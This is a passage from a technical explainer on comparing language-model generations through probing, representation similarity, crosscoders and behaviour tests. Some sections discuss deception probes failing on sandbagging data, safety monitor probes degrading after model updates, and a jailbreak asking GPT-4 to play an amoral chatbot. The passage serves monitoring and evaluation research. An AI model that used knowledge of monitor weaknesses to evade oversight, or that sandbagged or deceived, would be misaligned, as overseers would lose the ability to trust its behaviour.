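The neural network probe is barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but memorises far more. Comparing layers is more like comparing model generations. Layer 1's accuracy is 0.6 points higher than layer 2's, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in layer 1, and that the probe uses this as a shortcut. Something similar could happen between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, because Llama 3.1's larger vocabulary turns more words into single tokens, which may make them easier to identify.

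Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues criticise control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy is to memorise the tags, which makes the task a poor imitation of a linguistic one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity gave the wrong ranking. Its method, which prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier, reached 74% on the control task and so looked the least selective, although other tests in the study indicated otherwise. Control accuracy measures the probe's own capacity only if the activations don't make the random task easier, and sometimes they do. As an alternative, Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts how many bits it takes to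 transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe, so a probe that has to memorise a lot gets a worse result.

Comparisons of generations can use random labels more simply, to show how much each model's scores vary by chance. Maruyama and Pace shuffled the labels "safe" and "unsafe" in their training data 20 times, extracted a new direction each time, and tested it with the true labels. The average AUROC was 0.512, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But scores varied much more between runs at later checkpoints, where some random directions scored very high or very low. If a model's activations form two tight, well-separated groups, a random direction that tilts even slightly towards one group will rank nearly all the prompts correctly, or nearly all of them the wrong way round. The formula above doesn't cover this, because it assumes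 that a useless probe orders the prompts independently. Each generation therefore needs its own set of runs with random labels.

Researchers can also limit the number of dimensions a probe uses. When Hewitt and Liang limited their linear probe to 10 dimensions, accuracy fell from 97.2 to 97.0, while selectivity rose from 26.0 to 33.0. Using the same small number of dimensions in both models would remove most of the advantage of width.

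### When the score has no room to rise

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, studied 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to 36,000. Using 240 pairs of sentences, the probes learnt to distinguish those that describe a moral wrong, such as "She betrayed the woman", from those that do not, such as "She greeted the woman". Averaged over the 16 layers, accuracy rose from 0.59 before training to 0.94 at step 4,000, then hardly changed, reaching 0.95 at step 36,000.

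To find changes that accuracy might miss, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations of the test sentences and measured how much it took to break the probe. This critical noise is

$$\sigma_\ell^* = \min\{\sigma : A(f_\ell,\, h_\ell+\varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where $h_\ell$ are the activations at layer $\ell$, $f_\ell$ is the probe and $A$ is its accuracy. In practice, the noise went up in steps from 0.1 to 100, and the first level to bring accuracy below 0.6 counted as critical. A layer with low critical noise is fragile. A wide gap between the two kinds of sentence makes a layer more robust, and so does a property that shows up in many coordinates at once.

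Most of the representation's apparent increase in fragility during training was a change in the scale of the activations. In the raw results, average critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, by which point late layers tolerated about seven times as much noise as early ones. But a given amount of noise matters less when activations are large, and their typical size grew about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations of every layer to the same size, late layers tolerated only about twice as much noise as early ones. The average critical noise over all layers then changed little, from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000.

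Raw critical noise is a doubtful way to compare checkpoints even at a fixed layer, where Reblitz-Richardson still considers it safe. In the study's own results, it fell in early, middle and late layers while the rescaled average stayed level, which suggests that activations shrank within the layers during training. Activations are even less likely to be the same size in two model generations, so only the rescaled measure makes sense for comparing generations.

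In a smaller experiment, Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned one copy of the step-1,000 checkpoint on fables and fairy tales, another on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and a third on Darwin's writing as a control. The probes reached almost the same accuracy in all three (0.740, 0.750 and 0.750), but average critical noise was 7.38 for the fables, 5.63 for the moral statements and 6.94 for Darwin. The copy trained on moral statements was fragile at 10 of its 16 layers, compared with 6 for the fables and 7 for Darwin.

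A later check found that this copy's activations were also about 10% smaller. After correcting for size and replacing the coarse noise levels with an exact calculation, Reblitz-Richardson got 1.37 for the moral statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two texts. The 95% interval for the difference between fables and moral statements ran from 0.01 to 0.91, barely excluding zero. The accuracies may not have been equal either, since a real difference of several points could go unnoticed with roughly 100 test sentences. The experiment shows that equal probe scores can go with unequal robustness, but it is weak evidence about how moral statements affect a model.

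Scores near their ceiling can also produce spurious trends. Acharya and colleagues compared how well a probe could read a word's last letter with how often the model answered correctly. The gap between the two shrank from 0.42 in the smallest models to 0.01 in the largest. But the probe already scored 0.99 or 1.00 in the largest models, so any improvement in the answers had to narrow the gap. They repeated the analysis on the logit scale, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches differences near 0 and 1, so that a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 counts about as much as one from 0.50 to 0.67. The trend was then no longer distinguishable from chance.

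### What else separates the two sets of prompts?

A probe can also score near the maximum from early in training. Maruyama and Pace built difference-of-means probes from harmful prompts in one public dataset, BeaverTails, and harmless ones in another, Alpaca. The AUROC was around 0.9 or higher from the earliest checkpoints, when the weights were still close to their random starting values. A network with random weights has learnt nothing about harm, but it gives every token its own random vector. Its activations therefore carry information about which words a prompt contains, which a probe could use to separate the two datasets because they use different words.

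The early scores dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8 when a language model rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary. Maruyama and Pace then paired harmful prompts from other datasets with harmless versions that kept the same sentence structure, and the untrained network scored closer to chance, between 0.5 and 0.7. The early scores were high again when the harmless versions also differed in sentence structure. Reblitz-Richardson's probes started much lower, at 0.59, probably because the paired sentences in that study differ by a single word.

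An untrained network is therefore a useful baseline. Meta didn't publish Llama's starting weights, but anyone can build a network with the same architecture and random weights. If the probe scores 0.80 on that network and 0.85 on the trained model, most of the 0.85 can be explained without Llama's training.

A simpler baseline uses only the text. On Reblitz-Richardson's pairs, a classifier that used only word counts scored 0.86, so high probe scores on those pairs may be weak evidence that a model represents morality. Acharya and colleagues built similar baselines from a word's length and the set of letters in it. In the first version of their letter-counting task, only 2 of the 16 models beat this baseline, because long words contain more repeated letters and length alone largely predicted the count. After they redesigned the task so that length, repetition and the letter being counted no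 longer predicted the count, 14 models beat it.

Subtracting a text baseline doesn't change the difference between two generations' scores if both models receive the same prompts, because the baseline is the same for both. With a baseline of 0.65, the invented scores of 0.70 and 0.85 become 0.05 and 0.20, which are still 0.15 apart. The newer model might score higher only because it makes the surface cues easier to read. To rule this out, the researcher needs prompts in which the cues don't predict the label, or a second dataset with different cues.

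Reblitz-Richardson did this with pairs such as "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" and the same sentence with "humiliate" in place of "protect". There were four types of pairs. The probe was trained on three types and tested on the fourth, which shared almost no key words with the others. Its accuracy on the final OLMo 2 1B model was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for a classifier that only counted words.

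Deception probes can fail badly on a dataset they weren't trained on. One experiment trained probes on five Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, to separate honest from deceptive replies in role-playing dialogues. The probes then scored replies from a dataset about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In all five models, they ranked honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones. The table shows the results for the three Llama models.

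| Model | AUROC on unseen role-playing dialogues | AUROC on sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.863 | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.908 | 0.221 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.936 | 0.157 |

Larger models score higher in the first column, but the model with the highest score there has the most strongly reversed ranking on the second dataset, so the first column alone doesn't show that larger models represent deception better. Reversing the probe's sign would turn 0.157 into 0.843, but nobody could know to do that without labelled examples from the new dataset. One dataset consists of free conversation and the other of multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learnt a feature of style that happens to go with deception in one and honesty in the other. A much larger model wrote all the replies, so the experiment doesn't show how the smaller models represent their own deception.

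Transfer can also work fairly well. *How well do truth probes generalise?* tested about 1,500 truth probes on Llama 2 13B across 18 datasets. The best probe, chosen on validation data, averaged 93% of the accuracy of probes trained directly on each dataset. This measure is generous, since guessing on yes-or-no questions already gives 50% accuracy. In a comment on that post, another researcher reported that truth probes seemed to transfer better in larger Llama 2 models. If that is correct, transfer could be a better basis for comparing model generations than scores on data similar to the probe's training data.

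*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tried to identify which cues such probes use by testing eight published probes for truth, lies or deception on data in which truth and one possible cue conflict. In one test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction and the false one, "[11]", follows it, so a probe that tracks obedience to instructions will misclassify both answers. Other tests made false answers more probable than true ones, or gave the model a persona with a false belief. Each probe failed at least one test.

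A probe that tracks compliance rather than truth could easily mislead someone comparing generations. If a developer trains a newer model harder to follow instructions, the probe's score might improve even if the model's representation of truth hasn't changed. Von Klinski and colleagues also point out that several earlier probes were trained on data in which the system prompt, the text that sets up the model's role, revealed the label. They avoided this in their own dataset by placing the true and the false reply after the same system prompt.

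Whether larger models appear to represent spelling better also depends on which token the researcher probes. Acharya and colleagues probed for each word's last letter at two positions. Larger models had no reliable advantage at the word itself, in a sentence that asked no question, but decodability rose clearly with size at the end of a prompt that asked for the last letter (a correlation of 0.73 with the logarithm of the number of weights).

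An activation's position can even predict its label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it succeed when copied into another run. Early activations helped more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. As a control, the paper shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

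Software can also pick the wrong token. Programs that process several prompts at once pad the shorter ones, and Gemma 2's tokeniser puts this padding on the left instead of the right. An early version of Acharya and colleagues' code didn't account for this, so it took activations from the wrong tokens and gave Gemma 2 9B a score of 0.098 for naming a word's first letter. The model got every word right when it ran on one prompt at a time. If Gemma 2 had been the older of two generations, its successor would have seemed much better.

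Differences in chat templates, the markers that developers put around each turn of a conversation, can also distort a comparison of probe scores. Llama 2 and Llama 3 use different markers, so a probe on the last token of a formatted prompt reads a different token in each model. A researcher can instead probe the last token of the user's own text, and run both models with and without their templates. If the newer model scores higher only with the templates, the formatting is a likely explanation.

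### A fair comparison

Suppose the older model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, and the newer one has 80 layers and 8,192. The researcher would start by collecting the prompts, because later steps can't correct flaws in them. She would match test prompts and ordinary prompts in length, format and topic, and check that a classifier based on word counts can barely tell them apart. She would then divide the prompts into three groups, for training the probes, choosing the layer and reporting the scores. She would keep each benchmark's prompts in a single group, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising benchmarks from its training data.

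In each model, she would take 12 evenly spaced layers and read the same stretch of text. She would rescale the activations and keep only the 100 directions along which they vary most in the training prompts, so that the probe would use the same number of layers and coordinates from both models. This reduction could discard a property that causes only small variations, so she would repeat the comparison at full width. She would also repeat it with shuffled labels and with untrained copies of both models.

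She could estimate the uncertainty in the difference with a paired bootstrap. She would draw prompts at random from the third group, allowing repeats, until she had as many as the group contains. She would calculate both models' AUROCs on that draw, record the difference, and do this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences gives an interval for the true difference. Some prompts are hard in both models, and using the same draw for both cancels out that shared difficulty. If the prompts come from only a few benchmarks, she should draw whole benchmarks instead, which will usually give a wider and more realistic interval.

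If the newer model's lead fell from 0.15 to 0.01 on these prompts, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.05, most of the original rise probably came from how the first prompts looked. If the lead stayed near 0.15 at both widths, and well outside the range of the shuffled-label runs, she could conclude that a linear probe can recover the property more easily from the newer model. The older model might still carry the same information in a form that no linear probe can recover.

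## Is it the same representation in both models?

Two probes can have equal scores and still detect different things. Suppose half the test prompts are multiple-choice exams and half are invented scenarios, such as an assistant coming across evidence of fraud. The older model's probe ranks every exam above every ordinary prompt but places the scenarios at random, and the newer model's probe does the reverse. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, the average of 1.0 and 0.5, so a researcher who saw only these overall scores might think nothing had changed.

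She could find out by comparing the two probes' scores prompt by prompt. She should do this separately for test prompts and ordinary ones, because any two probes that work will agree to some extent across the whole set. Even close agreement would show only that the probes rank the prompts similarly. To find out whether the two models share a representation, she has to compare their activations, which use different coordinates.

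### Why a direction doesn't carry over

In the earlier two-number example, test prompts had mean activations of (5, 6) and ordinary prompts had (2, 2), so the probe direction was (0.6, 0.8). Now suppose the newer model has the same activations rotated by 90 degrees, so that every (x, y) becomes (−y, x).

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of test prompts | (5, 6) | (−6, 5) |
| Mean of ordinary prompts | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) |
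| Scores of the two means with the old probe, (0.6, 0.8) | 7.8 and 2.8 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Scores of the two means with a refitted probe | 7.8 and 2.8 | 7.8 and 2.8 |

The old probe can't separate the two means in the newer model, although no information has disappeared. A refitted probe finds the direction (−0.8, 0.6) and works as well as before. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0, which would normally suggest that they have nothing in common.

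The rotation need not affect the model's output either. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) give the general argument in *From Plato to Aristotle*. If a network multiplies its activations $h$ by weights $W$, then replacing $h$ with $Vh$ and $W$ with $WV^{-1}$ leaves the result unchanged for any invertible $V$. For example, a layer that doubles the first number and adds the second turns (5, 6) into 16. The rotation changes (5, 6) to (−6, 5), and a layer with weights −1 and 2 turns that into 16 as well. Some components of real networks restrict which $V$ will work, but there is no reason to expect two training runs that start from different random weights to arrive at the same coordinates.

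Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both use 4,096 numbers per token, so a probe trained on one would run on the other without an error message, but its scores would be meaningless. Scores can be meaningful across checkpoints of one run, or between a base model and its post-trained versions, because each model starts from the weights of the one before and largely keeps its coordinates.

### Comparing how models arrange the same prompts

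Some measures avoid the problem by comparing relationships between prompts instead of individual coordinates. For $m$ prompts, the researcher calculates the inner product of every pair of activation vectors, which gives an $m \times m$ table $K$ for each model. Rotation doesn't change this table. Prompts with activations (4, 3) and (1, 2) have an inner product of 10, and so do their rotated versions, (−3, 4) and (−2, 1). Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two such tables are:

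$$\text{CKA}(K^A,K^B)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K^A_{ij}\,\bar K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(\bar K^A_{ij})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(\bar K^B_{ij})^2}} .$$

The bars mean the researcher first subtracts each model's average activation. A value of 1 means the two models arrange the prompts identically, apart from rotation, position and overall size. Because both tables are $m \times m$, the models can have different widths.

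CKA is poor at tracking a single property because the directions along which activations vary most dominate the result. Suppose the older model's activations vary in only two independent directions, one for topic and one for whether the prompt is a test, which is the property the researcher wants to track. If topic has ten times the spread, the two variances are 100 and 1. If the newer model keeps the topic direction and loses the test direction completely, the CKA between the models is 100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100), or 0.99995, barely below the maximum of 1. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that just three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA when they compared image and text models on a large set of captioned photographs.

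*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that activations depend on the input as well as the model, so the choice of prompts also affects the result. If the prompts differed in little except whether they were tests, that difference would have more influence on the result.

CKA can also be high for unrelated activations. If the researcher shuffles the prompts in one model, so that each prompt is compared with a random one, the average CKA is $\sqrt{r_A r_B}/(m-1)$, where $m$ is the number of prompts and $r$ is a model's effective number of dimensions. With 400 prompts, this is 0.10 if each model has 40 effective dimensions and 0.50 if each has 200. Newer models may therefore seem more alike only because their activations vary in more directions.

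Other measures compare only each prompt's nearest neighbours. For each prompt, the researcher finds the 10 most similar prompts in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. For $m$ prompts, the share expected by chance is 10/($m$ − 1) regardless of width, so this measure is fairer for comparing models of different sizes, though it ignores how far away the neighbours are.

### Learning a map between two models

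If the coordinates differ by a rotation, the researcher can try to learn it with orthogonal Procrustes, a method that finds the rotation (or reflection) that brings one model's activations as close as possible to another's on the same prompts. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used it in *The Birth of Knowledge* to map nine smaller Pythia models into the coordinates of the 12B model, with 26,074 exam questions as prompts. They then applied features learnt from the 12B model alone, such as one for genetic variation. Fewer than 5% of the concepts were active in the 160M model, compared with about 95% in the 410M model.

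The result shows only the model size at which the 12B model's features start to respond to the smaller models' activations. It doesn't establish that Pythia acquires nearly all its concepts between these two sizes, because a 160M model could represent genetics in its own way, or the rotation could fit narrow models badly. Sawmya and colleagues checked the fit with CKA and a similar measure, but both can miss a small feature. Probes refitted on each model would better test what the small ones contain.

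A general linear map can stretch activations as well as rotate them, so it usually fits better than a rotation alone, but like a wide probe it can also fit chance patterns in the data. When there are fewer prompts than coordinates in the first model's activations, the map can usually fit perfectly even if the two models' activations are paired at random. Researchers therefore need to test the map on new prompts and compare it with one trained on shuffled pairs.

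Stitching is a stricter test. The researcher feeds the mapped activations into the remaining layers of the second network and checks whether that network still performs its task. Koepke and colleagues trace the idea to work on image networks from 2015, which found that early layers were easier to interchange than later ones. A successful stitch shows that the first model's activations contain enough information for the second network to perform its task, but not that the first model uses that information in the same way.

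Another option is to describe each prompt by its similarity to a fixed list of anchor prompts. These similarities don't change when the representation space is rotated, so a probe trained on them can be applied to another model without learning a map between the two models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) takes this approach with safety probes for Qwen2.5 models.

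### Crosscoders and features that only look new

The methods so far compare whole sets of activations, or need a researcher who already knows which property to look for. A crosscoder searches for differences without being told what they are. It learns a large dictionary of features, called latents, which it uses to reconstruct the activations of two models at once. Each latent $j$ has one strength $f_j(x)$ for a given text, shared by both models, and a separate direction in each:

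$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}} .$$

Training keeps the number of active latents small so that each one might represent a recognisable concept. If a latent's direction has length zero in the base model but not in the chat model, it is natural to conclude that chat training created the concept. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders in 2024, used this criterion to identify "chat-only" latents.

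*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of these latents are artefacts of the training penalty. The original crosscoder keeps latents sparse with an L1 penalty of $f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$ on each latent. This penalty can produce artefacts in two ways.

Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty removes a concept that is present but weak in the base model. If a concept has true strength $c$ in one model and $f$ is fixed, the length that minimises squared error plus a penalty of weight $\lambda$ is $c-\lambda/(2f)$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda/(2f)=0.2$, a strength of 1.0 in the chat model becomes 0.8, and a strength of 0.1 in the base model becomes zero. Chat training then appears to have created the concept, when it actually made an existing concept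 ten times stronger.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a concept that both models share into two latents. For example, it can represent refusal with a single latent that has a direction in each model, or with one latent for the chat model and another for the base model. The L1 penalty is the same either way, so nothing discourages the split. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

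They tested the 3,176 chat-only latents of an L1 crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they measured how well it could explain the base model's activations compared with the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Many supposedly chat-only latents had ratios as high as those of shared latents. This problem largely disappeared when they replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of text. The latents that remained specific to the chat model included some for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

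Base and chat versions of a model share their architecture and starting weights. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply crosscoders to models with different architectures. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B. Because the models' tokenisers differ, the researchers first had to match up stretches of text, which gave them 100 million pairs of activations. They also reserved some latents for each model that could not be used to reconstruct the other model's activations.

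Among the reserved latents, they found one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, one in Llama for American exceptionalism and one in GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering with these latents changed the models' answers accordingly. They also checked the shared latents by using them to translate a direction for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from Llama into Qwen. The translated direction made Qwen sycophantic too.

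Reserving latents guarantees that the crosscoder will show differences, whether or not they are real. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested their method on artificial data where they knew which concepts were exclusive to one model. It found more of those concepts than the standard crosscoder did, but generally produced more false positives. For the real models, they added an independent test. They learned a linear map between the two models, used it to transfer each latent, steered both models with the latent, and had a language model judge whether the effects were similar. Most of the reserved latents did not transfer, which supports the claim that they are exclusive, although a poor map would produce the same result. The method would be a good source of hypotheses for comparing Llama 3.1 with Llama 4, but each hypothesis would need its own test.

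### Are models converging on one representation?

If all capable models came to represent the world in the same way, most of these difficulties would shrink with each generation. Huh and colleagues proposed such convergence in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They gave 1,024 captions to language models and the matching images to vision models, and found that the items' nearest neighbours in the two kinds of model overlapped more as the language models improved. Part of their explanation was that few representations suit many tasks at once and that bigger models are more likely to learn them. When they measured similarity with CKA instead, they found only a "very weak trend", even between models of the same kind.

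In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that model size inflates such trends. Wider models have a higher CKA by chance, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best score. To correct for both, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times, repeated the search for the best layers each time, and set $\tau$ to the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceeded. For a raw score $s$, the calibrated score is $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if that is negative. A raw score of 0.60 with $\tau=0.50$ becomes 0.20, while a raw score of 0.45 with $\tau=0.10$ becomes 0.39, so calibration can reverse the order of two pairs of models.

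After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour agreement and ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

Koepke and colleagues question the neighbour evidence too. A language model and a vision model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 image–caption pairs, but only 0.8% in a collection of 15 million. In a small collection, both models may pick the same picture of a car because it is the only one. With more to choose from, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. Agreement stayed stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, which suggests that the models share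 broad categories but not fine detail. Koepke and colleagues also found that the original trend levelled off in recent language models on tests of reasoning and knowledge, though *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that it continues if the captions are clean and informative enough.

Shi and colleagues think both re-analyses go too far. The shuffled maximum tends to come from the layers with the most effective dimensions, which may not be the layers that gave the real score, so the correction can subtract too much. In the Llama 1 models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and model size into −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, the trend kept its original direction. They also attribute at least part of the fall in neighbour agreement to the measure, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it among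 15 million items than among 1,024. They think global convergence is still an open question.

These positions have different implications for comparing two generations of language models. If representations converge fully, newer generations would differ by little more than a rotation and a change of scale, so a map learned on ordinary text should allow an old probe to work on the newer model. If only neighbourhoods converge, a rotation won't be enough because distances still differ, and the transferred probe could misrank prompts even though each prompt keeps its neighbours. If models share only broad categories, a map might preserve the difference between medicine and law but lose the difference between a test and a realistic request on the same topic.

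Most of this dispute concerns images and text, but two language models are an easier case. In the same enlarged collections, Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models of the same kind, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours. Six language models also ordered captions within a single category very similarly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 across developers. A learned map between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 therefore has a reasonable chance of working for many properties. However, none of these studies tested evaluation awareness, and the CKA example shows that overall agreement can be very high even when one property is lost entirely.

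Similar output also doesn't establish whether two models share a representation. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, found that answers from different developers' models have become more alike over time, but noted that this could happen with or without a shared internal representation.

### When an old probe stops working

When two models share their starting weights, a frozen probe is informative. The researcher trains it on the earlier model, applies it unchanged to the later one, and compares it with a probe refitted on the later model.

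| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Still works | Works | The information is still readable along the old direction |
| Fails | Works | The information moved, or the new probe found a different cue |
| Fails | Fails | The information is gone, or a linear probe can no longer read it |

The middle row is ambiguous because refitting uses labels, so the new probe may have learnt a surface cue such as prompt length. Realignment reduces this risk. The researcher runs unlabelled text through both models, learns a map from the later model's activations to the earlier model's, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. Because the map is learnt without labels, it can't pick up a new cue from them, but it can still reconstruct the old signal from something that only correlates with it.

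In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) used all three approaches on routine updates to the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The updates included quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, and LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional weights that developers can keep separate or merge into the model. QLoRA does the same on a quantised model. Before the updates, Duan trained and froze probes at six layers of each model for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and prompts that call for refusal.

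| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

How much a probe's performance fell depended as much on the property it detected as on the update. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, but only 8% of the refusal probes did, even though some updates trained the models on refusals. Training a behaviour therefore doesn't necessarily shift the representation a probe uses.

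In 42 cases, probes that Duan refitted recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so a probe that had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80 would typically return to 0.898. In a separate set of 216 probes, realignment without labels repaired all 111 that needed it. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half the loss or had an AUROC above 0.70, but the averages were close to the original scores. For personal information, they were 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps learned from shuffled pairs made the probes much worse. These results suggest that fine-tuning mostly moved the information rather than erasing it.

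The 2,520 measurements behind the table come from two models and a handful of fine-tuning runs, and many of the probes differ only in their layer or their sample of training prompts, so the evidence is narrower than it may look. Realignment may also work less well after heavier training. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that, across the post-training stages of Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B, realignment sometimes did worse than refitting the probe, and sometimes worse than leaving the old probe unchanged.

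A frozen probe can also fail in practice while its AUROC stays the same. If an update raises every score by 2, an alarm with a fixed threshold will go off more often. Researchers who compare a deployed probe across versions therefore need to report its false alarms at the old threshold as well as its AUROC.

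## Has the behaviour changed, or only the way it was measured?

Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. In the first edition, the researchers asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

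Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering yes. They tested both versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version almost always called these prime too, while the June version almost always called them composite. On this evidence, GPT-4 had switched from guessing "prime" to guessing "composite".

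That October, Chen and colleagues published a revised study with 500 composite numbers added. Their breakdown of the answers gives these rates.

| GPT-4 version | Primes correct | Composites correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The March version now looks competent on both primes and composites, but most of the composites were easy. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where 67% of composites end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called only those numbers composite would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right, or 84% overall. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked that way, but the March version failed on Narayanan and Kapoor's composites, which excluded any with a factor below 30 and so couldn't be identified by their last digit.

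The code test had a different flaw. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 50 easy exercises from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, and submitted its replies unaltered to the site's automatic judge. The judge accepted 52% of the March replies and 10% of the June ones. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the June version put formatting marks around its code, and that the study had not checked whether the code itself was right. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the judge still accepted 52% of the March replies, but it now accepted 70% of the June ones. The large decline had disappeared, though a gain of nine exercises is weak evidence that GPT-4 had become better at programming. The prompt had asked for only code, so the original decline was still real for anyone whose software ran the replies directly.

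### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Narayanan and Kapoor explained the dispute by distinguishing capability from behaviour. A model may be able to do something but not do it in response to a particular prompt. They argued that models acquire capabilities in pretraining, which developers rarely repeat, whereas fine-tuning is cheap and frequent and can change behaviour greatly.

A model's tendency with a given prompt format is its success rate with that format, and its capability is the highest success rate it can reach with any format. A high score with one format therefore shows that the model has the capability, provided it couldn't get that score by guessing, but a low score doesn't show that the model lacks it, because another format might produce a higher score.

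Another test by Chen and colleagues shows the difference, and its questions don't all have the same correct answer. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1, as with 13, which becomes 1 + 9 = 10 and then 1. The researchers asked GPT-4 how many happy numbers lay in each of 500 short ranges, with and without an instruction to think step by step.

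| GPT-4 version | Asked for the answer only | Asked to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| June 2023 | 32.0% | 35.2% |

Accuracy fell by 48 points between the two versions when the prompt included the instruction to write out the steps, and rose by 5 when it didn't. The June version mostly ignored the instruction, and the average reply shrank from 2,164 characters to 10, so the tendency to write out the steps had clearly changed. Whether the June version could still count happy numbers is harder to say, since neither prompt brought the ability out. Showing that it could would require finding a prompt that made it write out its steps, then checking the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor's general point about fine-tuning makes it plausible that the ability survived, but is not a measurement of it.

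How often a model refuses also depends on the prompt. Chen and colleagues asked 100 sensitive questions plainly, then again inside a "jailbreak", a story that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot. Between March and June, the share of questions GPT-4 answered fell from 21% to 5% when asked plainly, and from 78% to 31% with the jailbreak. For the older GPT-3.5, the share rose from 2% to 8% when asked plainly but fell slightly, from 100% to 96%, with the jailbreak. Both kinds of prompt therefore support the claim that GPT-4 had become more cautious, but for GPT-3.5 the direction of the change depends on which kind is used.

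### Nine sources of false change

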